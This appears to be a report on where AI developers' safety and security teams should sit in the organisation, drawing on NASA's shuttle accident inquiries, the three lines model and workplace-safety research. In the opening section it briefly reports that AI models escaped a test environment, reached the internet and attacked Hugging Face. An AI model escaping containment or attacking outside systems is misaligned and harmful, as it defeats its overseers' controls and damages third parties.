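# How leadership turnover and reporting-line changes affect internal safety and security teams

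## Whom safety and security teams answer to, and what can change

Companies that build advanced AI systems usually have a safety team and a security team. The safety team tests the company's models for dangerous abilities or behaviour and designs safeguards. The security team protects the company's systems and data from theft and intrusion. This includes protecting the model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere. The company earns money by releasing models, but both teams sometimes have to tell colleagues that a release is not ready or that a convenient way of working has to stop. Their managers strongly influence whether anyone acts on these warnings, and those managers change when team heads resign, new executives arrive, or chief executives reorganise reporting lines.

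A safety team's work follows the release calendar. Before a model is released, the team tests it on large sets of tasks, checking for instance whether it can guide a novice towards a dangerous pathogen or break into a network without help. The team then trains the model to refuse such requests, or puts filters around it, and tests it again. The Preparedness team at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did this kind of work. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), it assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them.

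Security work, by contrast, is continuous, because intruders can attack at any time, whether or not a launch is near. ASIS's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, a summary from an association of security managers, lists some of the tasks that the European Union's code of practice sets for AI developers, including integrity tests to guard against theft by staff, software that detects suspicious activity, and a team that monitors and responds to the alerts. The executive in charge of security is usually called the chief information security officer (CISO).

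Safety and security work overlap. TNW reports that in 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Testing those models was safety work, while keeping the environment closed was security work. The two teams can still report to different executives. Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps 'Spud' AI Model*, reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given up direct oversight of both. According to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, safety went to the chief research officer and security to the company's president.

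### What a reporting line controls

A reporting line is the chain of managers who set a team's budget, tasks, pay and promotions and can dismiss its head. A manager can use most of these powers without giving an order about a particular finding.

For a safety team, computing power matters as much as money. Its tests run on the same chips that researchers want for training, and a test that has to wait until after the release loses most of its purpose. A manager can also shrink the team without announcing it, by leaving vacancies open. IANS's *What is the Ideal CISO Reporting Structure?* (2025), a guide from a security advisory firm, describes a trade-off for CISOs. Many report to the chief information officer (CIO), who runs the company's computer systems, and benefit from a department that is used to large budgets and has staff to manage them. Under the chief executive or the chief legal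 officer, a CISO might have to set this up from scratch. The drawback of staying in IT is that colleagues come to see security as an IT problem and leave it out of anything IT does not own, such as paper records or software that employees install on their own.

The managers in the reporting line also decide which model the team tests first, when testing starts and when it counts as finished. A warning may pass through several of them on its way up, and each can forward, soften, delay or drop it. IANS advises CISOs to avoid a boss who insists on approving whatever goes further up. More than a third of director-level CISOs at companies with revenue above $1 billion are at least three layers below the top executives. Managers also influence pay, promotion and dismissal, so a team head whose bonus depends on the head of product can feel pressure without being threatened.

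A secondary reporting line, often called a dotted line, is a right to inform or consult someone who does not control the team's pay or budget. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, proposes one for AI developers. The chief risk officer (CRO), the executive who heads the risk-control function, would answer to the chief executive and also report to the board's risk committee. A secondary line gives staff another way to report bad news upward, but it does little to protect them, because their primary manager still writes their appraisal. Internal auditors, who check for the board whether a company's risk controls work, have the reverse arrangement, with their primary line going to the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) wants the board to hire and fire the chief auditor, approve the audit plan and provide the resources for it, while management may keep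 a line for administrative purposes.

Stop authority is the formal power to delay or block a training run, release or operation. A team can rank high on the organization chart without having it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, a cross-functional Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group may recommend release, further evaluation or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI 2026).

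A team may also depend on a sponsor, a senior executive who defends its budget and access, whether or not the team reports to that person. Companies rarely write down who the sponsor is. When the sponsor leaves, the team's position can change even if the organization chart does not.

### The three lines model

Many companies divide these duties using the three lines model, in which one group takes risks, a second oversees and challenges the first, and internal auditors check both. The model emerged around 2000 and spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when bank supervisors began to recommend it. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which publishes the best-known version, stresses that the lines are roles and need not match the organization chart.

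In Schuett's scheme, the first line at an AI developer consists of the research leads and product managers who build and sell the models, and the executive in charge of research or product above them. They are responsible for both the product and its risks. The second line consists of risk managers under the CRO, together with legal and compliance staff. They supply expertise that the first line lacks, and monitor and challenge its work. Internal audit is the third line and reports to the board. For a chatbot with a filter against requests for weapon designs, first-line engineers build the filter and are responsible for whether it works. A second-line risk manager proposes the failure rate that the company should tolerate, tracks the results and objects when the engineers cut the tests short. An auditor later checks whether those objections changed anything and tells the board.

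A safety team fits this scheme badly because it both designs safeguards, which is first-line work, and judges whether they suffice, which is second-line work. The IIA allows companies to blend the two. Schuett lists technical safety teams among those that could take on second-line duties, but he observes that they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, and he thinks companies should arguably not give them the job. Security teams also do both kinds of work. The IIA counts information security as a second-line subject, but someone on the same team usually runs the firewalls.

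This limits how much independence anyone can expect. Independence is a team's ability to reach and report a finding without the consent of those whose work it judges. Auditors protect theirs by taking no management decisions and by declining to vouch for activities they recently ran. A safety team that designed the filter cannot protect its independence this way. The IIA concluded in the 2020 version of its model that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting lines. A revised text replaced the 2020 version on 8 July 2026, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*. According to Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, the core structure survived, and second-line staff still need enough separation from the first line to spot patterns and emerging risks.

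In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, cited by Schuett, 75% of those who knew the model said that their organisation followed it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, and in 2022 he found no public sign that AI laboratories or big technology companies had adopted it. Critics say that second-line staff are too close to the people pursuing profit, often lack the skill to challenge them, and see only what the first line chooses to show. The European code has since moved developers some way towards a similar division of responsibility. ASIS reports that it requires them to allocate responsibility for risk at five levels, beginning with a supervisory body and the executive management. For a safety team, the model is more useful for naming and sorting duties than as evidence about where the team should sit in the organisation.

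### Four changes and one request for a delay

News reports tend to call four different events a "shake-up". Two are types of turnover, in which the person who holds a post is replaced, whatever the reason for the departure. The other two are types of reorganisation, which changes where a team is placed in the organisation or what the team contains, with or without a change of people.

| What happens | What is new | What stays the same |
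|---|---|---|
| The head of the team leaves | The person who speaks for the team | The executive above, the team's place and its members |
| A new executive takes over above the team | The person who sets budget, agenda and pay | The head, the team's place and its members |
| The whole team moves under another executive | The post to which the head answers, with that post's interests | The head and the members |
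| The company splits the team and distributes its work | The managers of most members, and sometimes the absence of any common head | The tasks, at least on paper |

Companies often make several of these changes at once. OpenAI did so in July 2026, when its head of safety systems left after a merger of safety and research. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that the merger put the safety teams under a vice-president of research and safety. Considering each change separately requires a hypothetical example.

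Nine days before a release, an evaluation lead on a developer's safety team finds that the new model coaches testers through a network break-in in 6 of 50 attempts, despite its filter. She wants a two-week delay so that engineers can retrain the filter and she can repeat the tests on a larger scale. She has no authority to stop the release, so she takes the request to the head of safety, who reports to the company's president. An advisory group then makes a recommendation and the chief executive decides, much as at OpenAI. The president has no release target of his own and has secured a reserve of chips for the team, so he is its sponsor as well as its boss. Under this arrangement, only the chief executive is likely to overrule her, and only after the advisory group has seen the six failures. Anyone who tried to deny her the chips she needs would face opposition from the president. The request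 would be ignored only if the head of safety didn't pass it on, and he has reported worse results to his superiors before.

Suppose the head of safety resigns that week and an interim head takes over. Everyone's formal powers stay the same, but the team loses the old head's standing and the unwritten promises made to him, such as the research group's promise to lend two engineers in an emergency. The interim head may also want the permanent post, which the president fills. He can describe the six failures as a known limitation to be fixed in a later update, and the request then lapses without anyone refusing it. But a successor with a strong record elsewhere might persuade people who had stopped listening to the old head.

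Suppose instead that the head of safety stays and a new president arrives. The request goes up the same afternoon, but the new president sees that chips his predecessor budgeted for are idle, and lends them to the research group for the quarter. The evaluation lead cannot repeat her tests, even though nobody has overruled her, and the advisory group has to decide on the basis of 50 attempts and an untested concern. If the team's sponsor had been someone outside its reporting line, such as the chief scientist, the change of president might have affected the team little.

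If the whole team moves under the head of research, he gains the power to overrule it. His staff trained the model, and his own targets include the release date. Before the advisory group hears of the result, he can tell the head of safety that it is too weak to report. By the definition above, the team is no longer independent unless it has a secondary reporting line to the board and someone dares to use it. But he also controls the chips and the engineers. If he takes the finding seriously, work on the filter starts within the hour, and next time the evaluation lead can begin her tests months earlier.

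In the last variant, the company splits the team. The evaluation lead joins the group that ships the product, her colleagues who test for biological dangers join another, and no one replaces the head of safety. Her new manager can overrule her, and her tests compete for money with product features. If the biology testers have seen the same filter fail, no one connects the two results. Schuett warns of such gaps, in which each of two teams assumes that the other has a risk covered. But TNW points out that a central team can become a place where people file warnings without acting on them, and that distributing the work puts the analysis next to the engineering. The engineer who can retrain the filter may now work beside the evaluation lead and finish in four days, which would make the two-week request unnecessary.

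When a safety team is split up, much depends on whether its staff still report to the same leader. TNW, following the *Financial Times*, reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says the leads for each kind of risk all report to the company's head of safety.

### What to measure

Whether such a change has hurt a team depends on the outcome in question. A team's independence shows partly in the rules on who can dismiss its head, who may edit a report before the board sees it, and whether the head meets board members without management present, as the IIA wants for auditors. A more demanding test is to compare the team's drafts with the versions that reached decision-makers and count the findings that were removed or weakened.

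Resources are the staff, money, computing power and access a team has to work with. They are easy to count, but the counts can mislead because a team at a fast-growing company can double in size and still fall behind. IANS recommends that CISOs track ratios, such as security spending relative to revenue, the IT budget and research and development spending. For a safety team, the nearest equivalents would be its share of the company's chips, the hours of testing per released model, and the gap between what executives promised and what the team received.

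A team is effective to the extent that its work reduces danger. Schuett would look at whether the company has reduced risks to an acceptable level, whether executives and the board know how large the main risks are, and whether the company complies with the rules. One could also compare the number of dangers the team found before release with the number outsiders found afterwards, or count the days between a finding and a working fix. Incident counts are unreliable because a team that looks harder finds more, and the worst accidents are so rare that a few years without one are weak evidence that the team is effective.

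These outcomes can move in opposite directions. The evaluation lead lost independence under the head of research but may have gained chips and engineers, and people who argue about where such teams belong mostly disagree about how to weigh that loss against that gain. One view is that a safety or security team should answer to someone outside the groups that build and ship models, because a manager who gains from a release should not control the people who judge it. Another is that the team belongs inside development, where it has "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, as OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen said in defence of his company's merger. A third view, summarised in the subtitle of *The three lines of defence*, an article on the finance site Risk.net, is that the organisation chart matters less than how well a company manages its risks. For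 a safety team, that mainly depends on whether powerful people back it and whether it has the authority to stop a release.

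## The case for a reporting line outside development

Advocates of placing safety and security teams outside development point first to incentives. A chief executive or board judges the executive who builds a product largely on whether it ships on time. If the safety team reports to that executive, he controls the safety lead's pay, budget and agenda. The safety lead has a reason to soften or drop warnings that would cause delays, and the executive can stop any that reach him. Reporting to the chief executive or board instead lets the safety lead raise warnings without going through the development executive.

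Much of the evidence on this argument comes from NASA, which lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with seven astronauts aboard. Investigators of both accidents looked closely at whom the safety staff reported to.

### The argument and the objections to it

An executive has reason to care about safety, because a catastrophe would ruin both the product and his career. But his superiors notice a missed launch date at once, whereas a safeguard that nobody tested properly may cause no harm for years. Dulac, Owens and colleagues (2007) pointed out in *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis for NASA's Constellation* that neglect of safety during development shows up later than a cost overrun or a delay, which tempts project managers to cut back on safety.

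Safety may also conflict with schedules and budgets less than executives think. MIT researchers built a computer model of spacecraft development with the help of 44 NASA employees. In the model, very aggressive schedule enforcement changed the completion time by less than 2% but seriously harmed safety. Giving safety work a higher priority cut costs, because engineers had less to redo. If the same held at an AI developer, a well-informed head of product would want a strong safety team. But these figures come from a simulation, and an executive who believes that testing will make the company miss the launch date will act on that belief.

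When the safety team reports to the head of product, he controls its budget. People disagree about whether this does harm. He may fund the team better than a distant headquarters would, since he knows which tests his engineers need. Defenders of an outside line reply that when money runs short, he has to choose between his own project and the people who slow it down, and he can cut the team's budget without explaining it to anyone. With a separate budget, someone who has no launch date to meet has to approve the cut, though that person may still approve it.

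A safety lead who knows the release date and will need more chips next month may soften a warning without being asked, calling six failures in 50 attempts "occasional". But many warnings fail for other reasons. An overworked analyst never puts the data together, or a specialist sincerely comes to share his colleagues' optimism, and a reporting line outside development would fix neither problem. Supporters of independence can fairly reply that the product executive decides how many analysts there are, and that people who share targets tend to share optimism. But this changes their claim, because dependence would then do harm mainly by reducing the number of warnings written, which is much harder to prove than the deletion of a paragraph from one.

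The weakest step in the argument is the last one, that a higher reporting line produces unfiltered warnings. Investors judge a chief executive on delivery too, and at an AI developer he also has to raise the money for the next model. He may therefore filter the safety team's warnings as the product executive did, and he reads more reports and understands each of them less well. One answer is that he bears the full consequences of an accident and oversees several products, so a single launch matters less to him, but this is not very convincing at a company with one main product. A board committee, to which internal auditors already report, has no launch target, but it meets rarely and depends on what management shows it. A higher reporting line is thus unlikely to help much if the team lacks money and powers that the product executive cannot withdraw, as was the case when NASA tried it.

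### Challenger

Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, when rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters and hot gas escaped. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) titled a chapter of its 1986 report "The Silent Safety Program". In many hours of testimony, no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. The day before the launch, officials at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, held a teleconference with the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, and nobody thought to invite a safety representative. The team that made the key decisions during the countdown didn't include one either.

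The commission traced part of this silence to reporting lines. Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw hardware development. At Kennedy Space Center, the launch site, most safety offices reported to the supervisors responsible for preparing shuttles for flight. In the commission's words, safety offices worked under "the very organizations and activities whose efforts they are to check". Marshall's safety workforce was also shrinking while the number of flights rose.

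A central safety office can be understaffed as easily as one inside a programme. NASA's chief engineer, at headquarters, had overall responsibility for safety and did not answer to the shuttle programme, but he had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

At least one warning in the record was not passed up to senior managers, which fits the argument for independence well. After serious O-ring damage on a flight in 1985, Marshall placed a launch constraint, a formal notice that a problem is severe enough to justify not launching, on the next six flights. The rules required Marshall to inform the shuttle's programme managers, but it did not.

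The reporting line explains other failures poorly. In the first nine shuttle flights, engineers found only one case of O-ring trouble in the type of joint that later failed. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, more than half of the missions had some. Nobody analysed the trend, although Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance, ran an office responsible for noticing such trends. He told the commission that NASA had the data and that, properly assembled, it "jumps off the page at you". In 1983 NASA also dropped the requirement that project offices report flight safety problems and trends to the programme managers. Martin Raines, the director of safety, reliability and quality assurance at the Johnson Space Center, had proposed the change. He later explained that he had wanted to streamline the system because the old requirements were unproductive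 once the shuttle was in routine operation.

No product executive had to silence Raines. He may have absorbed the belief within the programme that shuttle flights were now routine, which would still support the weaker form of the argument. But the commission found his action hard to understand, and nothing in its chapter shows that a different boss would have prevented it.

### A new office without the money

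The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office with agency-wide authority, enough staff and independence from the programmes. Its head would report directly to NASA's administrator. But according to NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, the commission also proposed a safety advisory panel within the shuttle programme that would report to its manager. It wanted that manager to control all programme funding.

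NASA created the headquarters safety office in July 1986. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), its new head had no direct authority over safety work in the rest of the agency. The programmes and centres still funded the safety staff at the field centres. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, objected in 1990 that these staff "were not entirely independent" and recommended central funding, which NASA never introduced.

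Two later reviews reached similar conclusions. In 1999 an independent team judged that NASA's safety organisation was not independent enough. In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety unit one of three "keys" to the certificate of flight readiness, which would have let it stop any launch. NASA and its main contractor would have held the others. The Columbia board agreed that an independent safety function should have the power to halt flight preparations, though it did not think the three keys were a perfect solution.

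### Columbia

On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth. Insulating foam had struck its wing during launch sixteen days earlier. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture and structure were as responsible for the accident as the foam.

By then shuttle managers were "buying" safety services from the field centres, so a programme's budget affected how much checking it received. The programme manager, who was responsible for the overall safety of the shuttle, had a safety staff of one. One division chief at Johnson held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters. He advised the programme on safety and also ran the safety review before each launch for headquarters, so NASA was asking him to assess his own work independently. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld observe in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn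 from the Columbia Accident* that the safety programme kept its name while most of its important functions disappeared or went to contractors.

During the flight, engineers on the Debris Assessment Team asked for pictures of the orbiter in space. Shuttle managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the foam had done dangerous damage without the images that might have shown it. They briefed mission staff for 40 minutes, and the managers in charge of the mission later spent three minutes on the matter.

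Safety staff attended the meetings at each of these stages but said very little. The board attributed this to "a lack of capability and resources independent of the Shuttle Program". Safety staff could endorse the engineers' analyses or argue against people who had more information, but they could not run their own analyses.

This evidence supports separate resources more clearly than a higher reporting line. The warnings that shuttle managers cut short came from engineers, and a direct line to the administrator would have been little use to safety staff who had nothing to report. David Woods, a researcher at Ohio State University who advised the board, counts independence as only one of four requirements for a safety organisation. The board also wrote, in the chapter *History As Cause* (2003), that retirements, resignations and transfers alone could not solve NASA's problems.

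### The independent technical authority

The board wanted to take some decisions away from the shuttle programme. A new technical authority would set the technical standards and be the only body able to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready for launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board separately recommended that NASA give its headquarters safety office direct authority over all shuttle safety staff, and its own resources.

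NASA listed 4,222 shuttle components whose failure could destroy the orbiter and kill its crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than 36% of those waivers had gone ten years without a review. The power to grant or refuse a waiver is a form of stop authority, and the programme manager had held it while also being responsible for keeping the schedule.

The board took its models from organisations with better safety records. Naval Reactors, which runs nuclear propulsion for US warships, had completed more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its director serves for at least eight years. Both Naval Reactors and the Navy's programme for preventing submarine flooding separate the people responsible for technical requirements from the managers who watch costs and deadlines. The independent specialists make the safety decisions themselves, which goes further than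 having a group outside development monitor safety.

NASA gave the new authority to its chief engineer. He worked through "technical warrant holders", senior specialists with their own budgets and chain of management. They relied on "trusted agents", engineers with jobs on the projects. At a NASA conference in 2005, an employee of the space station programme complained that there was "no buy-in at the grassroots level" for what management was planning, SpaceNews reported. The same year, seven members of the group that checked NASA's response to the board warned that assessing the recommendations one at a time could give an exaggerated impression of what the agency had accomplished (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005, *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*).

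By 2007, NASA's rules for managing space flight programmes had already divided this authority among engineering, safety and health specialists and delegated much of it to the directors of the field centres. This brought the specialists closer to the hardware, but also to centres that had an interest in keeping programme work.

### How such an authority could decay

While setting up the authority, NASA asked researchers at MIT to look for ways the authority might fail. Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005), in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, listed about 250 risks and built a simulation to find the most important ones. Its nine connected parts covered, among other things, the launch rate, the age of the shuttles, the skills of safety staff, managers' sense of success, and the authority itself. These quantities change one another over time.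 For example, a run of successful launches makes managers complacent, so they cut safety work, and risk rises unnoticed because accidents usually take years to follow.

The researchers ran the simulation 200 times, randomly varying the authority's settings by up to 30% in either direction. In more than three quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time, but its influence still slowly declined. Success made safety look like a solved problem, so managers moved resources to more urgent work and the quality of the safety analyses fell.

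In the remaining runs, the authority gained influence quickly and then collapsed because it had some combination of too few staff, too little money and too little support. As incidents accumulated, the trusted agents, who also had project work, began to cut corners. Their fixes became less effective, which caused more incidents. After the first accidents, managers put more money into safety analysis, but by then the authority had lost the credibility it needed to use the results. Its overloaded staff issued large numbers of waivers so that the shuttle could keep flying.

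The researchers also found a gap in the authority's independence. Warrant holders were protected from the programmes' budgets and deadlines, but trusted agents and many of the employees whose analyses the authority relied on were not. The head of an AI developer's safety team could be in a similar position if they report to the board but need the research group's engineers to run tests. The most useful early sign of decline the researchers identified was whether the authority could still recruit the best people. The number of waivers grew too late to serve as a warning.

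The 75% share depends on the settings and equations the researchers chose, so it is not the probability that an independent authority works. They first modelled independence, in an earlier version of the simulation, by assuming better reporting, better safety reviews and more power for safety staff, so the fall in risk is unsurprising. The authority's own programme at NASA also paid for part of the research. The simulation is more informative about how an authority declines, although its timescale is that of the shuttle. In the successful run the researchers describe in detail, the serious accident comes around month 850, more than 70 years after the start, whereas an AI developer may reorganise its safety teams twice in one year.

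### The nuclear rule

US nuclear regulators require quality assurance staff at power plants to be independent, but let companies choose the organizational structure. Under Criterion I of Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, these staff must have "sufficient authority and organizational freedom" to identify problems, propose solutions and verify that the solutions are carried out. They must report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule" where these conflict with safety, and have direct access to the managers they need. NASA's 1986 reform would have failed this standard despite the new office at the top, because safety staff in the field still depended on the programmes for funding.

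AI developers have made few comparable commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve developers against practices from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Only Anthropic described a similar post in detail, and it scored 75%. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company may have a risk officer whom its framework doesn't mention.

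David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI and left in 2026, wants the industry to draw on safety experts from nuclear engineering and aviation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. But the nuclear rule would not transfer easily. Quality-assurance staff at a reactor mostly check work against written requirements, such as the permitted size of a flaw in a weld. An AI safety team often has to invent the test and argue about what result would be acceptable, and it needs help from the people who built the model to do this. Independence from cost and schedule still makes sense, but completely separating the team from the engineers might leave it unable to do its work.

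### What accident inquiries cannot show

After an accident, investigators examine one organisation in detail. If its safety staff depended on the people whose work they checked, that dependence looks like a cause. To find out whether it was, the investigators would also need to study organisations with the same structure that had no accident, and independent safety teams that failed.

Suppose that safety teams report to development at 80 of 100 companies, and that five of the 100, chosen at random, have accidents. On average, four of the five will have a safety team that reports to development. The inquiries into those four accidents could truthfully report this arrangement, and a reader of all five reports might conclude that it was dangerous, although in this example it made no difference.

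At NASA, funding safety staff from the programmes they oversee has not always produced a weak safety programme. The shuttle flew 87 missions between the Challenger and Columbia accidents without losing a crew, while its safety staff still depended on programme money. After 1967, Apollo also funded the safety offices that were supposed to oversee it, yet the Rogers Commission praised its thorough procedures and extensive safety programme. Dependence may still have made the shuttle's problems worse as budgets shrank.

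The Columbia Accident Investigation Board studied successful organisations, but it chose them for their success, and they differed from NASA in many ways besides their reporting lines, including their training and their protection from budget cuts. It reported that launches verified by the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks rockets for the US Air Force and is free of cost and schedule pressure, had a failure rate of 2.9%, against 14.6% for commercial launches. The board took these figures from a briefing credited to the corporation, and the chapter does not say whether the two groups of rockets were otherwise alike. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also doubt that conclusions from research on unusually reliable organisations, which the board drew on, apply widely to complex and dangerous systems.

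An inquiry can establish who knew about a danger and where the message stopped, as the Rogers Commission did with the launch constraint at Marshall. But estimating how often the same arrangement leads to harm requires comparing many organisations, including those that never had an accident, as some researchers have done with bank risk officers.

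## The case for placing safety inside development

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued in July 2026 that the company's safety teams should work under a research executive. His reason, given in a memo that PYMNTS quotes from *Wired*, was that shorter release cycles had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told *Wired* that he wanted safety work "integrated with frontier-model development". The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) restates his reasoning as a case for involving safety staff in decisions about a model from the start, instead of having them review it only before launch.

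The main argument is that a safety team inside development has better access to information. An independent team can report problems, but it has to find them first, and the people building a new model know the most about it. A chief executive may also have little time for the team. According to Palazzolo and Efrati, Altman gave up direct oversight of safety and security to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and data centres.

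### What closeness provides

A developer settles much of what a model will be able to do months before anyone can test the finished version. Researchers choose the training data, the tasks the model is rewarded for and the tools it may use. A safety specialist who attends their meetings might learn in March that they plan to train the model on network break-ins. She can then ask them to leave out the most dangerous exercises and to reserve chips for tests at several points during training. A separate team that first sees the model in August would be too late to ask for either.

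Working inside development also keeps a safety team's technical knowledge current. Someone who reads the training code every week will notice that the model can now keep notes between sessions, and that last year's tests, which started each attempt without notes, no longer cover what it can do.

Safety problems tend to be cheaper to fix early. Changing the training data before a run starts may take an engineer a few days. After the run, the company has to retrain the model or put a filter around it, and either may delay a launch that customers expect. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* makes a similar point about safety teams that arrive at the end of development. Some evidence comes from construction. The Safety and Health Innovation Network's literature review *Role of Occupational Health and Safety (OHS) Professionals* (2026) cites research by Lingard and colleagues, who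 found that the earlier a project considered safety, the more effective its risk controls were. That finding does not show how much money early advice saves.

The last advantage is trust. Engineers are more likely to mention a half-formed worry to a colleague at the next desk than to a department that may hold up their launch. A separate team can lose this kind of contact without anyone intending it. It hears of plans late, so it objects when they are hardest to change. Engineers start to associate it with delay and invite it to fewer meetings. It then knows less, its warnings become vaguer, and managers find them easier to dismiss.

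The review reports that managers regularly ask workplace safety staff about technical details but rarely about strategic choices, such as which machinery to buy. In a French survey, 44% of safety staff had no place in management committee meetings and 45% felt isolated. These figures cover safety staff in general, so they do not show whether embedded staff fare better.

### Security engineers in product teams

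Software companies face the same choice with security, and many put security engineers in the teams that write the product. Suppose one such team is designing a feature that lets customers upload tax documents. The security engineer draws up a threat model, a list of what an attacker might want and how they could get it. It shows that one stolen password would expose every customer's files. At this stage, the team can fix the problem by changing a page of the design. If a central security team found the flaw just before launch, the programmers would have to rewrite the storage system. After launch, they would also have to move existing customers' files.

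Such a company usually still needs a central security team to write rules for all the products, build shared tools and watch for intruders, who can enter through one product and move on to another.

According to TNW, many security organisations have moved specialists into the teams that build the systems and called the change an improvement. This is the organisations' own assessment, and TNW gives no figures on flaws or break-ins to support it. The comparison with AI safety is also imperfect. A security engineer can often settle an argument by breaking into the product in front of the programmers, and the fix is usually well known, whereas a safety evaluator may have only a failure rate to show and no reliable fix to suggest.

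### Woods's four requirements

Woods (2012), in *How to design a safety organization*, recalls that congressional staff reviewing NASA's reforms after the Columbia accident surprised him by asking how to design one. He began with why a safety organization's job is hard. Safety staff pour "cold water" on production by raising questions that stop work. When managers ask how to reduce the danger and still meet their targets, the safety staff have little to offer, which Woods calls the "empty gun". Managers listen after an accident, but push the safety staff aside as the memory fades.

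Woods concluded that a safety organisation needs four qualities at once:

- It is independent enough to challenge senior managers' assumptions about risk. This requires direct funding, and leaders whom someone outside the normal chain of command chooses and holds to account.
- It is involved in selected everyday decisions, such as setting technical standards, granting waivers and defining what counts as an anomaly.
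- It is informed about how people really do the work, which may differ from what managers imagine.
- It is informative, in that it uses this knowledge to change how managers see the risks and to direct money to the weak points.

He says that these requirements conflict. Safety staff have to be constructive colleagues to stay involved, but independent advice is often unwelcome and seems to get in the way of a decision. Managers who see the safety staff as a threat can keep them away from the real work and busy "tabulating irrelevant counts". Giving them a voice at the top does not solve this and may cut them off from operations. But staff who help run a project every day may come to share the assumptions they should be questioning.

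Woods's solution to the "empty gun" problem is to give safety staff control of enough resources to help line managers, for instance by paying for training in how to respond to anomalies. At an AI developer, the safety team might offer two engineers and some chips along with its objection. He also warns that safety spending matters most when an organisation can least afford it.

A merger like OpenAI's may well make safety staff more involved and better informed. By Woods's standard, the company would still need another way to keep them independent, because an executive in charge of development would control their funding and choose their leaders. His standard is untested. He based it on accident investigations and on research into fisheries and irrigation, where overlapping authorities can manage a shared resource without any one of them in command. He did not compare organisations that had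 all four qualities with others that lacked one.

### How safety staff gain influence

Safety staff in ordinary workplaces mostly advise managers they cannot command. *Bureaucracy, influence and beliefs* (Provan, Dekker and Rae, 2017) reviews research on the profession and identifies 25 factors that shape the job and four ways safety staff deal with colleagues: challenge, authority, influence and alliance. *A qualitative survey of factors shaping the role of a safety professional* (Van Wassenhove, Foussard and colleagues, 2022) notes that this review covered more than 100 publications from 30 years but still showed a shortage of empirical research.

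Some research supports embedding. In Australian studies summarised by the Safety and Health Innovation Network, safety staff relied most on reasoned argument, such as a detailed business case, and managers rated this the most effective tactic. Managers rated appeals to rules among the least effective, although safety staff commonly fell back on them when argument failed. These ratings only show what managers think of tactics used on them, and a manager who resents an appeal to the rules may still stop the work. Safety staff had more success when they understood the business and had good relations with senior managers, both of which are easier to acquire from inside. At a French construction company, safety staff gained access to purchasing and design decisions by cultivating people in key posts.

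Close relationships also make it harder to object. *Benefactor or burden* (Provan, Dekker and Rae, 2018), an interview study of safety staff at an energy company, found a tension between influence through relationships and formal authority. Safety coordinators on Danish building sites described a similar conflict between being "the policeman" and "the pleaser". *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that line managers' objectives took priority in safety staff's work, and that the staff often could not say what a task was for.

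Few studies have measured whether safety staff prevent injuries. The Australian OHS Education Accreditation Board's *The Value Statement for the OHS Professional* (2013) describes a search that found 58 articles, only two of which gave strong evidence that safety professionals add value. According to INSHPO, an international network of safety practitioners' organisations, both articles covered the construction industry and linked having a qualified in-house safety professional to fewer deaths and injuries.

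The only comparison of reporting lines in the Safety and Health Innovation Network's review favours a line outside the project. In a 2002 study of US construction, Hinze found a higher average accident rate where the safety professional reported to the site manager than where they reported to a senior safety manager or head office. The network's review cites this finding from a 2017 review by Provan and colleagues and gives no figures. Site managers may also have had their own safety staff on larger or more dangerous projects, which could produce the same pattern. A safety officer who reports to head office can still spend every day on site, so the finding is not evidence against working closely with the builders. RMIT University's *The role of the health and safety professional in the construction industry* describes a research project to compare safety professionals who are full-time members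 of a construction team and report to its manager with advisers who report to a senior safety professional.

### When the finding is unwelcome

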